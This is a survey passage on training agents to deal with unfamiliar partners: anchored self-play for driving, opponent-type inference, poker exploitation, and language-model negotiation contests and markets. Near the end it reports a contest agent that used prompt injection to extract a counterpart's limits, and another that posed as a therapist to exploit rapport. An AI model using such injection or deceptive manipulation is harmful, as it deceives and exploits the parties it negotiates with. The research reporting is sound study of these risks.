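More recent research applies the approach to self-driving cars. Self-play can teach a car to reach its destination without crashing, but the car may learn to squeeze through gaps that human drivers would leave. *SPACeR* (2025) discourages this by penalising the car at every time step of training for diverging from the predictions of a model trained on human driving. The car therefore gets guidance long before it crashes or arrives. The model's predictions draw on the whole traffic scene, while the car observes only its own surroundings.

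Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much human driving such an anchor needs. They first trained a network to imitate between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recordings collected by Waymo. A new driving policy then learned by self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years. It earned one point for reaching its destination and lost one for a collision or for leaving the road, with an added penalty for differing from the imitator:

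$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\tau(\cdot \mid o) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o))\big],$$

where $o$ is what the car observes. The average covers situations that the learning policy reaches itself, so the anchor also guides it in traffic that the recordings don't contain. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from piKL's and mainly penalises the policy for neglecting actions that people take. Jacob and colleagues had found that the exact form mattered little for their purposes.

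The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 new scenarios in which all other road users repeated their recorded movements. They compared the policies with SMART, a method that relies on imitation.

| Method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
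| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding half an hour of driving demonstrations to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data added little. But the cars left the road about twice as often as with self-play alone, so the overall success rate hardly changed. The half hour doesn't include the road maps, starting positions and destinations, which the simulator also took from Waymo's recordings.

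The recorded road users could not react, so the test can't show how a driver would respond to the car. A car that waits for others will do well against recordings whether or not real drivers would have let it go first. The recordings may also contain nothing like other companies' self-driving cars.

### When the new agent resembles neither people nor older agents

In the second market, where most recorded buyers were hard and most sellers pliant, the anchored buyer learned to make the hard offer 99 percent of the time. If a new supplier's agent is always firm, this buyer earns an average of about 8 dollars, compared with 600 for an even buyer. Changing $\lambda$ does not solve the problem. Raising it pulls the buyer towards the old records, in which 80 percent of buyers are hard. Lowering it lets the buyer plan more freely, but the buyer still expects the seller to be pliant.

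Diplodocus's varied $\lambda$ doesn't help here either, because it covers players who follow human conventions more or less closely but gives them all the same anchor. A developer could instead plan with several anchors, such as one each for people, last year's agents and programs written by a language model. The planner would still need to estimate which anchor applies, and an agent with a completely new convention might not fit any of them.

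Results from games among AI agents provide only limited reassurance. Diplodocus scored well against other agents, but most of them had learned from human games. They were also either published agents or ones from the same laboratory as Diplodocus, so none was a rival's new system designed to be hard to predict.

Anchoring may work better when both developers use the same data. If the retailer and the supplier both anchor their agents to public records of human bargaining, the agents may choose the same equilibrium even though neither bargains like a person. The records then serve as a convention, so the developers don't have to exchange code or private information. But a developer who would profit more from a different division than the human one has a reason to use a different anchor.

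The small amount of data needed for driving also creates a risk. Cornelisse and colleagues compare the data's effect to data poisoning, except that the few examples improve the model instead of ruining it. They didn't test a misleading anchor. If half an hour of good driving can change a policy this much, a small set of unrepresentative negotiations might too, and a supplier could produce such a set on purpose.

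### Binding commitments based on a wrong model

An agent with a wrong model can limit its losses if it notices the mistake in time and changes course. A binding commitment removes this option. In the game at the start of this section, insisting is better than yielding if the other agent insists less than 10 percent of the time. Suppose an agent estimates this probability at 5 percent and so expects an average payoff of 0.45 from committing to insist. If the real probability is 30 percent, its average payoff is −2.3. At that same probability, an agent that starts by insisting but can still yield when the other side refuses to back down averages 0.4.

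An opponent that knows the agent has this flexibility to back down has less reason to yield. Clifton therefore worries about commitment races. In the game of chicken, each driver gains by being the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window in view of the other. AI agents or the people overseeing them could likewise rush to commit to threats. The earlier they commit, the less they know about the other side, and both sides may commit at the same time. Greater transparency could help an agent notice a rival's preparations, but it also makes commitments more tempting because the rival can see them.

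Collecting more data before committing may not be enough to show which model of another agent is correct. Statisticians call a model unidentifiable when other models explain the same observations equally well. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* gives the example of one side wrongly believing that the other is bluffing about a nuclear attack. A bluffer and an agent that means its threat may behave identically until someone refuses to give in. An anchor learned from earlier encounters has the same limitation if everyone who was threatened gave in.

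In one of Clifton's examples, both sides avoid the conflict by committing to the same model. Two countries dispute a territory worth $d$ to each, and each would lose $c$ by going to war, whoever wins. If both trust a simulator that gives the first country a probability $p$ of winning, they can let a random draw with that probability decide who gets the territory. Their expected payoffs are then $pd$ and $(1-p)d$, and neither loses $c$. The arrangement still needs a way to make the loser accept the draw. Both sides must also trust the simulator, which may be hard if each has private information about its own strength.

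A developer acting alone can restrict which commitments its agent may make. Li and Huang's poker agent calculates the most a policy could lose without using the opponent model, and a developer could run a similar check before its agent makes a commitment. In the bargaining game, a loss limit of 1 would let the agent commit to yielding but not to insisting. A retailer could let its buying agent commit to a delivery date under a similar rule, but require human approval before the agent commits to walking away from a supplier the retailer can't replace.

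## Identifying the other agent and adapting during play

An agent that has made no binding commitment can watch how the other agent plays and adjust. Most methods for doing this follow the same loop:

1. Before deployment, the developer lists several types of other agent and trains a response to each.
2. During play, the agent observes a move and updates its probability for each type.
3. It chooses a response and acts.
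4. It observes the next move and returns to step 2.

The standard way to update is Bayes' rule, applied to types of agent rather than to hidden cards as in Hanabi. The agent multiplies its probability for each type $i$ by $\sigma_i(a)$, the probability that this type would choose the observed action $a$, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the seller in the simplified supply contract sends a few price quotes before the buyer makes its claim. Pliant sellers quote a low price in 60 percent of their messages and firm sellers in 40 percent. The buyer starts by treating the two types as equally likely. One low quote raises the probability that the seller is pliant to 60 percent, and a second raises it to 69 percent.

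After one low quote, the seller is probably pliant, but the hard claim would earn only 540 dollars on average, compared with 600 for the even claim. After two low quotes, the hard claim would earn 623. A buyer that always responds to the most likely type therefore switches to the hard claim one message too early.

The buyer's moves also affect what it can learn. Both types of seller accept an even claim, so the buyer learns nothing about the seller's type from making one. Suppose the retailer expects ten identical contracts with a seller that has a 60 percent chance of being pliant. A hard claim in the first contract costs 60 dollars on average but reveals the seller's type. The buyer then earns an average of 780 dollars instead of 600 in each of the other nine contracts. This calculation assumes that the seller doesn't notice the test and refuse on purpose.

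### Choosing a response in a pursuit game

*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar et al., 2026) compares ways of choosing among prepared responses. In its game, two pursuers chase an evader across a 25-by-25 grid for at most 100 time steps. One pursuer moves above the buildings and has a wide view. The other moves on the ground and sees less, but only it can catch the evader. The evader tries to reach a destination that the pursuers don't know, and obstacles often hide the evader from them.

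The types are levels of reasoning. A level-0 evader mixes the shortest route with random movement, and each higher-level evader has learned to escape pursuers one level below it. The researchers trained a pair of pursuers as a response to each of the nine evaders, then tried three ways of selecting a response at every time step.

The offline classifier is trained to recognise the evader's level from games in which the pursuers stick to one response throughout. In deployment, the classifier picks the most likely level, and the pursuers use the response trained for that level. But each new estimate can change the pursuers' response, which produces histories that were not in the classifier's training data.

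Dataset aggregation corrects this distribution shift by training the classifier on situations that its own choices create. The classifier selects responses during training games. The researchers then label the resulting histories with the evader's true level, add them to the data and retrain the classifier. They repeat this many times, keeping the latest 200,000 labelled time steps.

In the last method, a network takes the same histories as input and learns by reinforcement which response leads to more captures, without identifying the evader's level.

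The offline classifier's accuracy began to fall after about five time steps. The retrained classifier was more accurate throughout, and its accuracy generally rose as the game went on. Its return was also about 8 percent higher. But the network trained on reward had the highest return, 11.2 percent above the retrained classifier's and 19.8 percent above the offline classifier's.

Part of the gap may arise as it did in the supply contract, where the response to the most likely type is too risky while other types remain possible. Kalanther and colleagues add that even a correct identification can select a poor response. Each response was trained to play from the start of a game, so if another response has already sent the ground pursuer to the wrong side of the grid, the response that matches the evader may never have been trained on such a position.

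The network trained on reward chose the matching response only some of the time. Late in the game, it did so about as often as random selection would, or less often. Yet the choice mattered, since in games played from the start with a single response, the matching one had a win rate 32 percent higher on average than the others.

Kalanther and colleagues also tested an oracle that lets a classifier choose the response at first, then learns the true level and uses the matching response for the rest of the game. The later the oracle learned the level, the worse it did, and after a long enough delay it did worse than the network trained on reward. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an oracle that learns the level near the end has let the classifier play almost the whole game and must do about as badly as the classifier. A clearer test would start all nine responses from the same mid-game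 positions and compare their results.

If the explanation is right, the developer should also train the responses starting from the middle of the game, much as Gessler and colleagues restarted Overcooked from saved states. For example, the developer should train a retailer's even policy with sellers that have already refused two hard claims.

The test evaders were the same nine used in training, and the pursuers trained with the right probability for each. The study therefore tests choosing among known types, not meeting an unfamiliar agent. The pursuers also didn't need the nine responses to play well. A network that learned the pursuers' movements directly reached about the same return, although it needed two and a half times as many training steps at this stage.

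### Partners sorted into learned types

Another company's agent may not fit any of the levels of reasoning that a theory defines. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) instead derives the types from recorded games between artificial agents. Its method, TALENTS, starts like GAMMA, by compressing each player's behaviour into a short list of numbers. It then clusters these lists and treats each cluster as a type. A single agent trains with partners generated from all the clusters and is told which cluster each partner comes from.

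In a real game, the agent has to work out the cluster itself. Each cluster predicts the partner's next action, and its weight $w_i$ rises or falls with the accuracy of the prediction:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,\sigma_i(a)^{\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\,\sigma_j(a)^{\eta}}, \qquad w_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w_i' + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of clusters and $\eta$ controls how fast the agent learns. With $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the update is Bayes' rule. A positive $\alpha$ redistributes a little weight among all clusters at every step, so the agent can respond quickly if the partner changes its strategy.

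With the price quotes from the earlier example, a buyer that uses Bayes' rule and has seen twenty low quotes in a row needs twenty-one high ones before it considers a firm seller more likely than a pliant one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it needs only four, but it can never become more than about 87 percent sure that the seller is pliant.

The researchers tested this feature in Overcooked by replacing the partner halfway through the game. A version of TALENTS without the redistribution failed to recognise the new partner and scored less in the second half.

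The TALENTS experiments use a version of Overcooked with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. Each of the twelve test partners was trained with extra rewards for certain habits. The same method produced one of the three training populations, and the other two came from Fictitious Co-Play and maximum entropy training. The table compares TALENTS with GAMMA and with a single response trained on the whole population.

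| Training population | Agent | Open | Hallway | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | TALENTS | 710 | 636 | 596 | 34 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | GAMMA | 617 | 538 | 395 | 38 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Single response | 427 | 366 | 289 | 56 |
| Same generator as test | TALENTS | 842 | 643 | 648 | 57 |
| Same generator as test | GAMMA | 574 | 513 | 388 | 48 |
| Same generator as test | Single response | 470 | 454 | 640 | 79 |

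In the Ring kitchen, TALENTS kept a large lead when the test partners came from a different generator than the training partners. When both came from the same generator, the single response did almost as well. In this kitchen, identifying the partner's type therefore helped most when the training population was a poor match for the test partners. TALENTS also had the highest average scores in the Open and Hallway kitchens, but with the Fictitious Co-Play population its lead over GAMMA was small compared with the uncertainty in its scores.

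The single response won in Forced Coordination with every population. The researchers suggest that many of the generated partners are unskilled. In a kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone, an agent paired with such partners earns too little reward to learn from. TALENTS makes this worse by choosing difficult partners more often.

In a test that did not depend on any generator, 119 people each played one kitchen with all three agents. TALENTS had never trained on human play, but teams with it scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. Participants also rated it higher than the single response for trust and smooth teamwork.

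*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* claims that, with a truly new partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest known strategy. However, the theorem behind this claim limits only the agent's error in predicting the partner's moves, not the number of points the team loses. The pursuit game suggests that good prediction doesn't guarantee a good response.

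### Inferring what a partner intends

In principle, a single network could learn to adapt without any clusters, because it sees its partner's earlier moves. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) uses a small game to explain why training may not produce such a network. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob either guesses the number, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong, or passes and scores zero. He then learns the number.

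Each Alice has her own code. If the code is fixed and uses a different signal for each number, Bob can pass whenever a signal is new and guess correctly when it comes up again, which would score about 12 points on average. But he has to remember the code for the whole game, and ignoring his partner is much easier to learn. A single Bob trained with a growing pool of Alices settled on a fixed policy that suited the pool as a whole and adapted poorly to new partners. Selecting among specialised Bobs worked better with large pools.

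Their method for Overcooked measures how similar two pairs of agents, $A$ and $B$, are by swapping partners:

$$s(A,B) = \frac{J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2) + J(B_1,B_2)},$$

where $J$ is the score of the two named players. If swapping partners costs nothing, the similarity is 1. The method groups similar agents and trains a specialist for each group. During play, one network predicts the partner's intentions, such as fetching an onion, using what it learned from all the groups. Other networks make the same prediction from the standpoint of a single group. The agent uses the specialist for the group whose predictions come closest to the general ones.

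Ni and colleagues tested the method in seven kitchens. It scored higher on average than a single response, whether the cooks could see the whole kitchen or only part of it. When they increased the training pool from 5 partners to 75 in the Counter Circuit kitchen, the method gained more than the single response did. The test partners were new, but they came from the same generator as the training partners, which gave each agent randomly altered rewards. The result is therefore weak evidence about partners trained in some other way.

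One competing method used Bayesian updating to choose among specialists. It matched the actions of the test partner's original teammate more often than Ni and colleagues' method did, but scored lower on average. This fits the pursuit results, although action matching and score may also differ because a few actions matter much more than the rest.

### Learning from an opponent's past hands

In poker, two recent systems do without a list of types and train a network to adapt to the record of earlier hands. *StratFormer* does this in two phases. While the agent plays an equilibrium policy, the network learns to predict the opponent's actions from how often it has folded, called and raised in different situations. The network then learns to choose its own actions, partly by imitating the equilibrium and partly by imitating the best response to each training opponent. The weight on the equilibrium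 is

$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = 0.35\,\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{0.40}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds, the usual betting unit. The network therefore learns pure best responses to weak opponents and more cautious play against strong ones.

In Leduc hold'em, *StratFormer* earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play against twelve test opponents. Most of this gain came from one extremely aggressive opponent, without which the average falls to 0.041. *StratFormer* earned 0.050 less than equilibrium play against the equilibrium policy and 0.171 less against an opponent that called somewhat too often, apparently because it bluffed too much against a player who rarely folds. The researchers conclude that, besides having an accurate opponent model, the agent must learn how to use it. The test opponents were new,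 but the researchers had created them by distorting the equilibrium policy in the same way as for the training opponents.

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) train their agent on reward instead of showing it the best response. One part of its network summarises each finished hand, and another processes the sequence of summaries. The agent plays against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider selection of its past versions, and hand-written opponents with obvious weaknesses. The table gives its average winnings per hand in big blinds, with and without access to the earlier hands.

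| Game and opponents | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, seen in training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn poker, seen in training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn poker, new | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The history accounted for about half of the agent's winnings in Leduc poker. The researchers regard this as a lower bound, but it could be too high, because a network that has learned to rely on information can play unusually badly when that information is hidden. A separate agent trained without any history, and only against its own past versions, won about 0.5 per hand, so the estimate is at least plausible. The full agent nearly broke even against the equilibrium policy.

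The new opponents in Leduc combine or vary the styles used in training. For example, one raises 75 percent of the time, while its counterpart in training raises 95 percent. The same researchers wrote both sets of opponents, rather than using an automatic generator. None of the opponents changes its policy, except one in Kuhn that alternates between two styles every 50 hands. Murgoci and colleagues therefore tested whether the agent recognises a fixed weakness, not what happens when an opponent learns from being exploited. Their agent also lacks the kind of certified limit on losses that Li and Huang's method calculates.

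### Partners that learn too

If the other agent also learns, it has no fixed type for observation to reveal gradually. Bayesian updating then runs into a circular problem, which *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) describes using two players, Alice and Bob. Alice's initial beliefs must give some probability to Bob's actual strategy. If Bob is also Bayesian, his strategy depends on his beliefs about Alice's strategy, and her strategy depends on her initial beliefs. Each player's beliefs must therefore already allow for the other's, which is hard to arrange for agents built separately.

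Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly choose left or right and each get 2 points if they match. Bob can also choose a safe action that gives both players 1 point whatever Alice does. One version of Bob plays left until Alice plays right, then plays safe forever. Another version plays right until Alice plays left, then plays safe forever. Either first move by Alice makes one of the two versions play safe forever, so the best she can do is toss a coin, which averages 1.5 points a round with each version. If she knew which version she faced, she would average 2.

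Such unforgiving partners make learning impossible in an uninteresting way, so Loftin and Oliehoek exclude them. They assume that if Alice commits to any fixed action, her long-run average payoff will settle at the same value whatever happened earlier, so no mistake has permanent consequences. But Alice still doesn't know how long she must wait to find out what an action is worth.

This can take a long time if the other agent uses a common learning rule called fictitious play. Suppose Bob uses it, responding to how often Alice has pulled each of two levers, and both get a point when they pull the same one. Alice has pulled the left lever 1,000 times. If she then tries the right lever for 500 rounds, Bob stays on the left throughout and she earns nothing in those rounds. He would switch only after she had pulled the right lever more than 1,000 times, so a fair test takes more rounds the longer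 they have already played.

The main theorem concerns a repeated version of the lever game with $N$ equally good levers, where $N$ is at least 3. For any learning method that Alice uses, there is a Bob who meets the assumption but leaves her average payoff below that of her best fixed lever by at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. With ten levers, this shortfall approaches 0.32 points a round, in a game where a perfect match earns 1. Bob achieves it by steadily increasing the time for which Alice must stay with one lever before his behaviour settles. If she eventually stops experimenting, she may be stuck with a poor lever, and if she continues, she never sees what a lever is worth in the long run.

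The theorem assumes an endless game and lets Bob's strategy depend on Alice's learning method. It shows that no method works with every such partner, but a method could still work with most partners a developer is likely to meet. A supplier that wants to trade has no reason to build an agent that behaves like this Bob. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore propose assuming that the partner adapts in ways that make sense for the shared goal.

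### Learning from a population's recorded games

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, take up this proposal and obtain a positive result. Their games have a fixed length, and each player's payoffs are private and may differ from the other's. They make two assumptions about the population from which partners come:

- **Consistency.** Whatever the other player does, each member earns almost as much on average as the best single action would have earned against the same moves, with high probability.
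- **Compatibility.** When two members play each other, they do about as well as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them.

Consistency excludes the unforgiving Bobs, because if Alice keeps playing right, a Bob who plays safe forever gets 1 point a round when he could get 2. Compatibility is also necessary, because consistent players can settle on outcomes that are bad for both, and an outsider couldn't learn how to reach a good one even from unlimited recordings of them. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) applies the same two assumptions to conversational agents.

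Even under these assumptions, an outsider needs data to cooperate, because members may use a secret handshake. With two actions and a ten-move handshake, there are about a million possible openings. An outsider who guesses its part of the handshake fails 1,023 times out of 1,024, and the members then fall back on a cautious strategy. Even with recordings of half the openings, the outsider fails about half the time.

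With enough recorded games between members, an outsider can use a strategy called imitate-then-commit. It copies a member for the first $\tilde{T}$ rounds, which gets it through the handshake and leads to a good outcome. It then commits to a way of choosing actions for the rest of the game under which the partner's best reply earns the partner at least as much on average as before. Because the partner is consistent, it will do almost as well as that best reply would. The outsider therefore doesn't need to know how members play later in the game.

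The part of the error that depends on the data is at most

$$\frac{N^{2(\tilde{T}+1)}\,|\Theta|\,\tilde{T}^2 \log K}{K},$$

where $N$ is the number of actions, $|\Theta|$ the number of possible payoff types and $K$ the number of recorded games. With two actions and two types, about 600,000 games bring this bound below 0.1 if the outsider imitates three rounds. Four rounds take about 5 million games. Imitating all ten rounds of a negotiation as long as Liang and Xu's would take more than 200 billion. The method thus saves an enormous amount of data when members reach a good outcome early, but the requirement still grows exponentially with the length of the imitation.

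The guarantee also protects the partner rather than the learner. Loftin and colleagues measure how far the partner's payoff falls below what it would get in the worst equilibrium of the kind that defines compatibility. They expect that what is good for the partner will usually be good for the learner. This is reasonable for two cooks but not for a buyer and a seller, because a retailer could satisfy the guarantee by giving away its whole profit.

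Other companies' agents may not meet the assumptions. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's experiments often signed contracts that lost money for one side. An agent that kept signing contracts that lost it money would not be consistent, because it would have earned more by refusing every offer. A developer with access to another company's agent could test its consistency against many fixed strategies, but not against every possible one.

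The recordings are harder to get. They must come from the partner's population, so they don't exist for a new kind of agent. They must also include each player's private payoffs. An online marketplace could record the moves in thousands of negotiations between suppliers and retailers, but the participants would have good reason to keep their costs and resale prices secret.

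## Language-model agents from different developers

Game-theoretic methods need a list of actions and a payoff for every outcome. In poker, the actions are folding, calling and raising, and the rules determine the payoffs. A language-model agent negotiating a supply contract for a retailer can write anything, and the retailer may have told it to get a good price and stay on friendly terms with the supplier without saying how much the relationship is worth. With language models, the developer has to construct the actions and payoffs from text, along with the varied training partners that data augmentation needs.

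### Turning a conversation into a game

Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, treat short instructions to the model as its moves. Their method has five steps:

1. The developer lists a few instructions that the model can follow in its next message, such as to sound assertive or submissive.
2. The model writes a message under each instruction, the other player's model answers under each of its own instructions, and so on up to a fixed number of messages. This produces a tree of possible conversations.
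3. A language model reads each finished conversation and estimates both players' payoffs.
4. A solver calculates an approximate equilibrium, which gives a probability for every instruction at every point in the tree.
5. In the actual conversation, the agent draws an instruction with these probabilities and adds it to its prompt.

The researchers tried this on three tasks: trading fruit, scheduling a meeting and debating. The instructions set the tone in the trades, named a day for the meeting and set the style of argument in the debates. The solver repeatedly measures how much better each instruction would have done and shifts probability towards the better ones.

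Translating into text and back adds errors. In the debates, a separate model recognised the intended style in 75 of 100 messages. The payoff estimates were often off by less than 10 percent when the researchers used the larger of two versions of PaLM 2, a Google model.

The table gives average results over 200 generated games. The middle column is what a player gains by switching to the solver's guidance when neither player has been using it. The last column is what players could still gain by abandoning the guidance when both follow it.

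| Task | Gain from following the solver | Gain from deviating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | 0.038 | 0.009 |

A debate scores 0 or 1, so the gain there is about one extra win in ten debates. The small figures in the last column apply only to the instructions on the list, so they don't guarantee protection from a seller who writes something else. Both players in every game were copies of PaLM 2.

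Gemp and colleagues can add instructions to the list with policy-space response oracles, Lanctot and colleagues' method for enlarging populations. The procedure samples new instructions at random, keeps the one that earns the most against the current equilibrium, and then recalculates the equilibrium. In fruit trading, it added angry, relaxed and enthusiastic tones. This combines strategic modelling with augmentation, but the new tones still come from the same model.

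Long conversations are a problem because the tree grows exponentially. With four tones and two sampled messages for each, every turn multiplies the number of conversations by eight, so three turns produce 512 and ten produce more than a billion.

To avoid building a new tree each time, Gemp and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the solver's choices in 200 solved games, much as Bourgin and colleagues trained a network on a theory's predictions. They then calculated that players in new games would choose the imitator over the unguided model to act for them 76 percent of the time in fruit trading but only 44 percent of the time in scheduling. They suspect that the network's summary of the conversation contained little information about which day to propose.

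### Experience from self-play

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no solver and trains language models by having them play against themselves in tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, all of which are zero-sum. The work mainly aimed to improve general reasoning, and one small model's average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent.

A single model plays both sides, and it gets a reward only at the end of a game. If one side has an advantage, the model may learn from the advantage instead of from good play. The method therefore keeps a running average $b$ of the results $R$ for each role in each game and learns from the difference:

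$$b \leftarrow \alpha b + (1-\alpha)R, \qquad A = R - b.$$

Suppose a win at tic-tac-toe counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. After subtracting each player's average, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their performance fell.

The researchers also tested the trained models against Gemini-2.0-Flash, a Google model that was not used in the self-play. The table gives win rates in percent. The average also includes three games that were not used in training.

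| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Negotiation | Average of six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 17.5 | 21.5 | 15.6 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary instruction-trained model | 52.7 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 57.6 |
| Self-play on negotiation only | 27.7 | 16.8 | 39.1 | 48.6 |
| Self-play on all three games | 54.3 | 53.9 | 33.2 | 59.5 |

Self-play tripled the base model's average. Much of this improvement probably came from learning to follow instructions and make legal moves. In one dice game, the base model won 0.2 percent of the time, while the instruction-trained model and a model trained only on tic-tac-toe both won 97.6 percent. In negotiation, the game closest to the retailer's problem, both self-play models did worse than the instruction-trained model.

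The reward is also wrong for a supply contract. If the retailer trained its buyer this way and counted whichever side earned more as the winner, a split of 900 dollars to 300 would be a win for the buyer. A split of 600 each would be a draw, but so would a failed negotiation in which both earn nothing. The buyer would have no reason to prefer the even deal to no deal. The retailer would have to use profit as the buyer's reward, which brings back the problem of several equilibria.

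Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. The model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5 percent, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. They conclude that the model had learned to exploit the opponent's habits. This would help a retailer whose supplier uses Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, but only until the supplier's agent is updated.

### Varied partners from prompts

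Fine-tuning can turn one language model into several different partners. Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on tic-tac-toe, poker and negotiation, and each copy won between 57 and 64 percent of its matches against the other two in the game it was trained on. Changing the instructions takes much less computation and can also produce a wide variety of partners, as in the MIT competition that Clubic describes.

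For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, and every agent faced every other. The agents negotiated over a chair, a lease and a job offer. Entrants could practise beforehand, but they didn't know the other agents' instructions. The first analysis covers about 120,000 negotiations. The final total was over 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

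Agents told to be warm, meaning friendly and understanding, reached more deals but earned less from each. Agents told to be dominant earned more when they reached a deal. One entrant told its agent to use ruthless tactics, and other agents often walked away from it. Another entrant's agent posed as a therapist to build rapport, then used what it had learned to get a better price. It did well both at reaching deals and at earning from them. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so warm instructions may have differed from cold ones in other ways.

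The overall winner analysed its goals, limits and counterpart step by step before each negotiation, and its instructions included safeguards against revealing this reasoning. In Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis, it reached a deal 81 percent of the time. The agent that claimed the most profit hid instructions in its messages (prompt injection). It asked its counterpart to list three offers, from its opening bid to its best and final one, and promised that the answer would stay hidden. It then bargained knowing the other side's limit. The other agents rated it among the worst 4 percent to deal with.

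A retailer could train its buyer with sellers that follow these 253 sets of instructions, which include tactics such as the request for three offers. But because every seller would run on GPT-4o-mini, they would all share that model's weaknesses. The buyer could learn a trick that works on all 253 sellers but fails on a seller that runs on another company's model.

### Tests in unfamiliar situations

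Gemp and colleagues tested part of the proposed remedy, and Liu and colleagues tested self-play. The competition at MIT and the two tests that follow included neither a solver nor an agent trained with a varied population, so they measure the problem the remedy has to solve.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 25 teams entered agents. Each team wrote code that gave its agent a memory, did calculations or composed prompts. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters. They acted in five written stories, in which merchants haggled, friends chose a pub, workers considered a strike, villages negotiated an alliance, or contestants on a reality show played well-known games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

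The organisers tested each agent in two kinds of group. As a visitor, the agent joined a group made up mostly of unfamiliar characters and had to fit in with their customs. As a resident, it was in a group made up mostly of its own copies and had to cope with a few outsiders. Teams developed their agents with one set of scenarios, and the organisers scored the agents on 14 others with different characters.

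The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents clearly beat the baseline, which the organisers called a rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Agents often became distracted, acted selfishly or lost track of their goals. Smith and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the language model, Gemma 2. It was small even in 2024, so the low average doesn't show how well current models would do.

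Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested larger models in Microsoft's simulated market, where customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, talk to the businesses' agents and pay for an order. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's result is

$$U = V F - P,$$

where $P$ is the price, $V$ is the value of getting what the customer asked for, and $F$ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $V$ at twice the average price. Suppose a customer wants an 11-dollar dish at a restaurant with live music. Buying it at a suitable restaurant leaves 11 dollars of value after the price. Buying it for the same price at a restaurant without music loses 11 dollars.

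When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came very close to the best possible total. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading companies' models still did better than a strategy of buying the cheapest matching dish without asking about live music or parking. Alibaba's small Qwen3-14b did poorly in both cases, sometimes stopping before paying or buying far too much.

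Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. They also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer.

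A seller that knows a customer accepts the first suitable offer can exploit this. If the customer values a meal at 22 dollars, the restaurant's best response is to answer at once and ask for almost 22 dollars. Augmentation could help, because the developer can vary the number of businesses and the order in which their offers arrive. Bansal and colleagues report results for each model's market, but not for pairings of models from different companies. Liang and Xu paired models from different companies but did not train any of them.

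Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan. Bansal and colleagues note that current agents usually represent one side and assume that the other side is not an agent. This may change, since Google has introduced protocols that let agents from different companies exchange messages and make payments.

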